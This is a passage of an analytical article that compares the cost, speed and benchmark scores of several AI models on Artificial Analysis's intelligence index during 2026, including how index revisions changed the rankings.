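Gemini at medium effort matched GPT-5.6 Terra's score for $0.12 less per task. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) had already found that for every Terra effort level, some setting of OpenAI's Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less.

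Grok 4.6 tied with Sol at 61 and cost almost the same per task. Its strength was long projects. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that it needed about 53 turns per task, compared with 103 for Claude Opus 5, and used a quarter as many input tokens. Its rating on that test was 1,577, far above Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

Gemini still had advantages that a chart of score against cost doesn't show. It accepts both speech and video. GLM-5.3 Flash takes only text and images, and Muse Spark 1.3 takes video but not speech. Gemini was also much faster than GLM-5.3 Flash, which generates about 52 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

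### The price of an extra index point

Dividing the extra cost by the extra points shows how quickly higher scores became expensive:

| Change | Extra points | Extra cost per task | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low to medium | 5 | $0.17 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium to high | 2 | $0.17 | $0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) to Sol (max) | 2 | $0.37 | $0.19 |
| Sol (max) to Fable 5.1 (max) | 5 | $2.74 | $0.55 |
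| Fable 5.1, xhigh to max | 1 | $1.04 | $1.04 |

*The last row uses the 1 September cost of $3.76 for Fable 5.1 at max effort, measured alongside the cost at xhigh.*

Rounding makes the cost per point imprecise for small leads. Each point of Sol's lead over Gemini could have cost between $0.12 and $0.37. Most buyers didn't need to pay this, because Muse Spark also scored two points higher than Gemini and cost slightly less than Gemini did.

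The usefulness of an index point also depends on how the model gained it. A model can gain one point by raising its GDPval-AA rating by 100, by completing five or six more of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, or by cutting its hallucination rate by 25 percentage points. A software company might pay well for the extra Terminal-Bench tasks and get nothing from the other two improvements.

Success rates are easier to put a value on. Going from 50% to 55% on a company's own tasks removes a tenth of the failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Whether either improvement is worth the money depends on what a failure costs.

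Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, turn this into a formula. They point out that a Pareto frontier cannot choose between a cheap model that makes mistakes and an expensive one that makes fewer. They therefore put a price on waiting and on errors, and add both to the bill:

Full cost of a task = model cost + time taken × price of waiting + chance of an error × price of an error

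The suggested costs for a hospital that uses a model to write medical notes are more than $100 per error and about $1 per minute of waiting. An online shop might lose only $1 from a bad search result, but it loses customers with every tenth of a second of delay.

### When someone is waiting

Gemini generated about 300 output tokens a second at launch, compared with about 72 for Sol and 66 for Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis found that Gemini took longer per task at high effort (2.5 minutes) than Fable 5.1 did at medium effort (2.1 minutes).

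Fable at medium effort finished sooner because it produced far fewer tokens. At 66 tokens a second, it could have produced only about 8,000 in 2.1 minutes, a sixth of Gemini's 48,000. Those tokens would have cost about 42 cents, excluding input, so Fable was probably still more expensive than Gemini.

Fable lost this advantage at higher effort. Willison asked it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, it took 30 seconds, used 2,612 output tokens and cost 13 cents. At xhigh, the next level up, it took almost eight minutes, used 36,767 tokens and cost $1.83.

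On the index, Sol at max effort probably took about 3.5 minutes per task, since it averaged 15,000 output tokens in July. Fable 5.1 at max effort probably took 9 to 15 minutes, if output made up between half and four-fifths of its $3.69 cost.

If a person paid $60 an hour has to wait, each minute costs $1. Gemini's one-minute lead over Sol is then worth more than the $0.37 price difference, and its lead over Fable at max effort is worth at least $6 per task. For jobs that run overnight, the difference in speed is worth almost nothing.

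For quick exchanges, Gemini's low setting was the most attractive. It took 0.8 minutes per task and scored 52, and no other option was both faster and higher-scoring.

These times cover only text generation, not the time tools take to run tests or search for files. They also vary with the speed of each company's service. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 1.7 minutes per task in August and 2.2 minutes in early September, so Fable's lead of 0.4 minutes over Gemini 3.8 Flash may not have lasted.

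### What a failed task costs

This illustrative example uses the launch-day costs per index task but invented success rates. Suppose Gemini succeeds on some job 70% of the time, Sol 80% and Fable 5.1 90%, and someone finds every failure and reruns the job until it works.

A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, and (1 − p)/p of those attempts fail. The cost per success is therefore:

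Cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ p + cost of handling a failure × (1 − p) ÷ p

If each failure costs $5 to find and restart, a successful job costs $2.97 with Gemini:

0.58 ÷ 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.83 + 2.14 = 2.97

| Cost of handling each failure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.83 | $1.19 | $4.10 |
| $5 | $2.97 | $2.44 | $4.66 |
| $50 | $22.26 | $13.69 | $9.66 |

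*Illustrative cost per successful job.*

Gemini is the cheapest of the three if a failure costs less than about $2 to handle. Sol is cheapest between $2 and $21, and Fable above that. At a wage of $60 an hour, those limits equal two and 21 minutes of work. Fable becomes cheaper than Gemini at about $10 per failure.

The limits depend heavily on the gap in success rates. If Gemini succeeded 75% of the time and Fable 80%, a failure would have to cost about $46 before Fable was worth its price. If the two were equally reliable, Gemini would always be cheaper. Google plans to raise Gemini's price in January. If failures cost nothing, Gemini's cost per success would then be $1.66, which is more than Sol's at its September price.

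The example probably understates the cost of using the less reliable models, because it assumes that a failed attempt costs no more than a successful one. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a paper on what engineers' token spending measures, cites research showing that coding agents' failed attempts cost more because the agents use extra tokens reopening the same files and retrying repeatedly.

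It also assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But some jobs are too hard for a model, and repeating them wastes money. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by the expected cost of a correct solution, handles this by including a human expert as an alternative. If no model can do a job, its cost is the expert's fee.

### Bulk work with automatic checks

Automatic checks make failures easy to find, which favours cheaper models. For example, the developers of Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites, gave each model 21 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Hidden tests checked whether the finished software behaved correctly (Ruby on Rails, 2026), so nobody had to review the code.

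*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported results for Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3 Flash on the day Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. It did not test the new Gemini model, but Ruby on Rails (2026) had reported on that model's predecessor in August.

| Model | Attempts passed, out of 63 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75.00 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120.00 | $2.07 |
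| GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | $3.31 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45 | $17.85 | $0.40 |

*Default effort levels. The cost per pass is calculated from the other two columns.*

Fable cost about $57 more than Gemini 3.7 Flash and passed 13 more attempts, so each extra pass cost about $4.40. Fable was worth the extra money if a failed attempt, including redoing the work, would have cost the developer more than that. Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably have passed more often than 3.7 Flash, but it uses more tokens.

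Fable had six more passes out of 63 than GLM-5.3 Flash, at a cost of about $12 per extra pass. That figure is uncertain because the six-pass difference could be luck. If the true difference were only two passes, each extra pass would cost $36.

Retrying would not have fixed everything. Fable failed five attempts, and three of them were on the same task.

A company can also use two models. Suppose Gemini tries every job first, at $0.58 per job, and Fable gets the 30% that fail the checks. If Fable can do every job Gemini can, and two-thirds of the jobs Gemini can't, 90% of the jobs succeed, the same share as with Fable alone. The average cost is $1.69 per job, compared with $3.69 for Fable alone.

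The saving depends on reliably checking the small model's answers. Zellinger and Thomson tested a system in which the small model passed a question to the large one only when it seemed unsure of its answer. Using the large model alone was usually better, even when an error cost as little as $0.10, because a model can be confidently wrong. A hidden test checks the answer without relying on the model's confidence.

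OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* also recommends using different models for different steps of a job. OpenAI benefits from this advice because it sells models at several prices, but the arithmetic supports it.

Choosing one model for thousands of jobs based on list price is risky. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons on particular tasks.

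The harness can affect cost more than the choice between Gemini and Sol, whose costs per index task differed only 1.6-fold. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a finding that the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. The paper also cites a case in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned to the model, to save tokens, raised the bill by 7% because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

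### When mistakes are expensive

When errors are expensive, even a small gain in accuracy can justify the price of a flagship model. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs a doctor about $333 in malpractice payments. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit. Two-thirds of the lawsuits follow a genuine error, and the average payment is about $500,000. The estimate leaves out the harm to the patient, so the full cost is higher.

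Fable 5.1 cost $3.11 more than Gemini per index task. If an error costs $333, Fable would be worth the extra money if it prevented one more error than Gemini in every 107 tasks. It could never be worth it for the online shop that loses $1 from a bad search result, because the shop would spend an extra $3.11 per search to save at most $1.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model. In their experiment on difficult math questions, models that reasoned before answering were worth their higher price once an error cost one cent. When they priced waiting at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per error.

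Their advice assumes that the more powerful model makes fewer mistakes on the task, which was not always true in September. For example, Gemini beat Sol on the Vals AI finance benchmark, so the need to avoid expensive mistakes in that kind of analysis was a reason to choose the cheaper model.

Fable's higher cost was much easier to justify for general office work, because it had a large lead on GDPval-AA. At a wage of $60 an hour, the extra $3.11 is worth paying if Fable's better draft saves an employee just over three minutes of editing.

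Every model failed most of the tasks in Harvey's legal benchmark, so a lawyer would have to check everything from either Gemini or Fable. An hour of that lawyer's time would cost far more than the $3.11 difference between the two models, so the better choice would be whichever model's work was quicker to check and correct.

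## Did the comparison hold after September 2026?

Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed in third place, but it lost its price advantage over both flagships. Later in September, on a harder version of the index, GPT-5.6 Sol could match Gemini's score at about a third lower cost. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort level also scored higher than Gemini at its highest, and cost less.

| Index version | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
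|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (early September) | 59, $0.58 | 61, $0.95 | 66, $3.69 |
| 4.3 (later in September) | 41, $1.24 | 47, $1.99 | 53, $7.63 |
| 5.0 (from 27 October) | 31, $7.77 | No score listed | 49, $13.04 |

*Index score and cost per task. Gemini's and Sol's costs in the middle row come from version 4.3.2, a small revision that left both scores unchanged.*

Version 4.2, which came out on 4 September, is missing from the table because its announcement gave no score for Gemini.

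Artificial Analysis replaced most of the tests, so the fall from 59 to 31 doesn't mean that the model got worse. Only the gaps within each row are informative. Gemini's gap to Fable 5.1 grew from seven points to 12 and then 18.

### What changed in the tests

Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major releases. In September it introduced some of the changes early because, it said, models were improving too quickly to wait.

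| Test | Private? | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Yes | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| CritPt | Yes | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | – | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | No | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | – | – | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
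| GDP.pdf | No | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | No | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| SciCode | No | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| AA-LCR | No | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| τ³-Banking | No | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 6% | – | – | – |
| **Private share** | | **18%** | **40%** | **45%** | **60%** |

*"Private" means that the questions or the answers are unpublished. Terminal-Bench moved from version 2.1 to the harder 4.0 in index version 4.3. Index version 5.0 uses revised editions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam.*

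Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, which is much closer to a real office project than anything in the earlier index. The model works on business problems that would take people several weeks, using thousands of source files such as chat logs, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. It can take up to 500 turns per task, twice the limit on GDPval-AA.

Version 4.3 replaced the customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA, which was built with the automation company Zapier. Its 657 unpublished tasks involve simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes but scores zero on a task if it breaks any rule.

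Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that version 5 added two more long agentic benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether the maintainer of an open-source project would accept the model's change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks on the command line. Artificial Analysis also dropped 30 of the 70 CritPt physics problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt.

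### September: Sol became the better buy

On version 4.2, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among the AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z AI shared the Pareto frontier for score and cost. Gemini had already lost its place there to Muse Spark 1.3 on launch day and did not regain it on the new tests.

The revisions also removed much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead over its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its largest gain had been 12 points on τ³-Banking, which added 1.7 points to its index score. Version 4.2 cut that contribution to 0.6 points, and version 4.3 dropped the test. Gemini 3.7 Flash's best score on version 4.3 was 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Gemini 3.7 Flash*, so the lead had shrunk from three points to one.

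A table for version 4.3.2 from Artificial Analysis shows how Sol overtook Gemini on value:

| Model and effort level | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 41 | $1.24 | 71,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 40 | $0.93 | 53,000 |
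| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 |

With both models at their top settings, Gemini still cost 62% as much as Sol, almost the same as at launch. But Sol's lead had grown from two points to six, so a customer could lower Sol's effort level and still match Gemini. At high effort, Sol scored one point more than Gemini and cost 35% less. The one-point lead could be chance, but the saving is too large to be measurement error.

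Sol at high effort was also slightly faster. Gemini generated 308 tokens a second against Sol's 68, but it used more than five times as many tokens, so generation works out at about 3.8 minutes per task for Gemini and 3.2 for Sol.

Gemini later slowed to 141 tokens a second, less than half its September speed, according to an Artificial Analysis comparison with Muse Spark. At that speed, 71,000 tokens take more than eight minutes. Sol at max effort needed about six minutes in the September table.

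Two other rivals looked strong on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42 for $0.25 per task, a fifth of Gemini's cost at high effort. Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Gemini had grown from two points to four, but it was no longer cheaper than Gemini because its cost at xhigh effort had risen to $1.37.

Gemini was also cheaper than Sol at max effort by the total cost of running the index, which gives more weight to short questions. One full run cost $1,623 with Gemini and $3,465 with Sol at max effort. Sol at high effort was still slightly cheaper than Gemini, at $1,487.

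### October: Fable became cheaper as well

*Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Qwen3.5 4B*, from Artificial Analysis, lists Gemini's scores on version 5.0 as 31 at high effort, 30 at medium and 22 at low. The medium setting cost $6.26 per task. Artificial Analysis' November page for that setting lists the same score and cost, with token prices unchanged.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 38 at low effort and cost $4.47. It beat Gemini at high effort by seven points and cost 42% less, although Fable's list prices for fresh input and output were 13 times as high. On launch day, Gemini had led by one point at the same settings.

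Fable 5.1 did best at xhigh effort, with 50 points for $10.85. At max effort, it cost $2.19 more and scored one point less.

Google's planned price increase would make the comparison worse for Gemini. At the standard rates due on 1 January, the tokens Gemini used at high effort would cost $15.54 per task, more than Fable 5.1 cost at max effort.

These costs apply to long jobs with many turns and say little about short questions.

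### Did harder tests or unseen questions lower the score?

Scores could have fallen because the new tests were harder, or because Gemini did worse on questions its developers could not have seen. The difference matters to buyers because a model that is weak only on very hard tasks may still be excellent for routine work, while one that depends on familiar questions could do poorly on any new job.

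If the revisions had simply lowered every score on the same scale, models that tied before should have stayed level. They did not:

| Score on version 4.1.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash on version 4.3.2 | Other models on version 4.3 or 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 41 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh), 44 |
| 57 | 40 (medium) | GPT-5.6 Terra (max), 42; GLM-5.3 Flash, 42 |
| 52 | 33 (low) | GPT-5.6 Luna (max), 38 |

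Gemini lost two to five points more than models that had started level with it, so most of its 18-point fall at high effort was common to all the models.

A harder test can cause this kind of gap even when its tasks are public, as they were in both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0. In Google's launch table, Gemini and Sol were level on version 2.1 but 18 points apart on the harder version 4.0.

Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis tested it, down from 91.4% on the benchmark's earlier version. The gap between the highest and lowest scores of the three models grew from at most three percentage points to more than 30.

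The same approach gives a rough account of Sol's six-point lead on index version 4.3:

| Test | Private? | Sol's lead over Gemini | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 363 Elo | 2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 18.2 percentage points | 1.8 |
| GDPval-AA | No | 165 Elo | 0.8 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 5.0 percentage points | 0.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | −11.5 percentage points | −0.6 |

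*Calculated from results published in July, August and September. Gemini 3.7 Flash stands in for 3.8 Flash on the two private tests.*

These five tests account for a little over five of the six points, about three from public tests and about two from private ones. The estimate is rough because it mixes results from different testers and dates. Gemini 3.8 Flash may also have done better on AA-Briefcase than its predecessor, which would make the private tests' share even smaller.

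Google's models also did well on some private tests. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash led both AutomationBench-AA and AA-AnalystAgent, a private test of questions about spreadsheets and documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model answered 60% of the AA-AnalystAgent questions correctly on all five attempts, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 and 49% for Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash led the Vals AI finance benchmark, which also uses private questions.

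Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash follow the same pattern. It beat GPT-5.6 Terra on the private part of AutomationBench, 30.4% to 23.6%, but trailed it on Terminal-Bench 3.0, 14.9% to 20.8%. A model that depended on having seen the questions should have trailed on the private part of AutomationBench and led on Terminal-Bench.

The evidence from version 5 is less direct because Gemini's individual test results are missing. The new index spread scores further apart without lowering them all. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Gemini fell from 41 to 31.

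Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, fell behind similarly. The gap between the best of them and the leader grew from three points to 12. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on two non-private tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (the new edition of Humanity's Last Exam).

Removing public questions had little effect in the one case where Artificial Analysis reported it. The new edition of AA-Omniscience dropped the published questions and those that had become too easy, and the typical model's score fell by 0.6 points.

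Difficulty is therefore the better-supported explanation. But AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode are both long and private, so difficulty and unfamiliarity could both contribute to a poor result on either. A new public test can also be unfamiliar to a model trained before it came out. Separating the two effects would require scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty from the same benchmark.

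Biased grading is unlikely to explain the low scores, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is itself one of the three AI judges. Since version 4.3.1, it has compared models' work on AA-Briefcase alongside Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page.

### Why the cost rose fifteenfold

At medium effort, Gemini's cost per task went from $0.41 on version 4.1.1 to $0.93 on version 4.3 and $6.26 on version 5.0. Longer tests raised costs for other models too, but by much less:

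| Model and effort level | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 | Version 5.0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $5.98 | $10.04 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | $7.63 | $13.04 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $3.26 | $6.24 | 1.9 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | $1.24 | $7.77 | 6.3 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | $0.93 | $6.26 | 6.7 times |

*The earlier figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.*

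At medium effort, Gemini produced 84 million output tokens over the full run on version 5.0, fewer than the 95 million on version 4.3.2.

The weights make it possible to put a ceiling on what that output could have cost per task. A physics problem counts for more than any other single task in version 5.0, because 40 problems share 10% of the weight. Suppose Gemini had spent all 84 million tokens on those problems:

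84 million × (0.10 ÷ 40) = 210,000 tokens per weighted task

At $3.75 per million tokens, that comes to 79 cents. The true figure must be lower, so input accounted for at least $5.47 of the $6.26. That would buy about 7 million uncached tokens or 73 million cached ones per task.

Long agentic jobs can reach such totals. A model that takes 500 turns with an average history of 100,000 tokens reads 50 million input tokens. Google had said that 3.8 Flash takes extra steps on difficult problems, and version 5.0 contains many more difficult problems.

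Poor caching could have produced the same bill, because fresh input costs ten times as much as cached input. The published costs don't show how much of the increase came from extra turns and how much from caching.

More reasoning effort also improved Gemini's scores very little on the new tests. Going from medium to high effort cost $1.51 per task and added one point. Other models gained far more. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max.

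Gemini's average generation time per task at high effort also rose from 2.5 minutes on launch day to 16 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

### The models that replaced them

GPT-6 Astra was on the index by 4 September, two days after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. On version 4.3 it tied with Fable 5.1 at 53 and cost less than half as much.

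Astra was also a cheaper alternative to Gemini. At low effort it cost $0.82 per task, less than Gemini at medium. Artificial Analysis placed all five of Astra's effort levels on the frontier, which already included GLM-5.3 Flash, with a score of 42 at $0.25 per task. Astra must therefore have scored at least 42 at low effort, while Gemini scored 41 at high.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Sol's promotional price. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 4.3.2, five points more than Fable 5.1 had scored on version 4.3.

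By the time version 5 arrived, all three companies had stronger models on sale:

| Maker | Model and effort level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 50 | $10.85 |
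| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 31 | $7.77 |

*Index version 5.0, late October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis did not state Argon's cost in its announcement.*

GPT-6.1 Sol, the later model in GPT-5.6 Sol's line, scored 24 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash at about a sixth of the cost per task. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scored four points higher than Gemini at about an eighth of the cost. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line, scored 36 at max effort.

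Gemini 4 Argon gave Google a competitive flagship, though five models from Anthropic and OpenAI still ranked above it. Google remained strong on AutomationBench-AA, a private test, where Argon scored 78%, the highest of any model.

Anthropic and OpenAI updated their flagships again in November. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly stronger than another recent Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17% cheaper per task.

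Artificial Analysis now marks Gemini 3.8 Flash as deprecated and suggests Gemini 4 Hydrogen instead. The label means that Artificial Analysis measures the older model's speed and reliability every 18 hours instead of every six. Google still offers the model through Google AI Studio, its service for developers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the same label, and GPT-6 Sol is the suggested replacement. In late November it was still listed at $4 and $20, and at max effort it generated 113 tokens a second. Gemini 3.8 Flash had slowed to 131 tokens a second on the version 5.0 page, so it had lost most of the fourfold speed advantage it had at launch.
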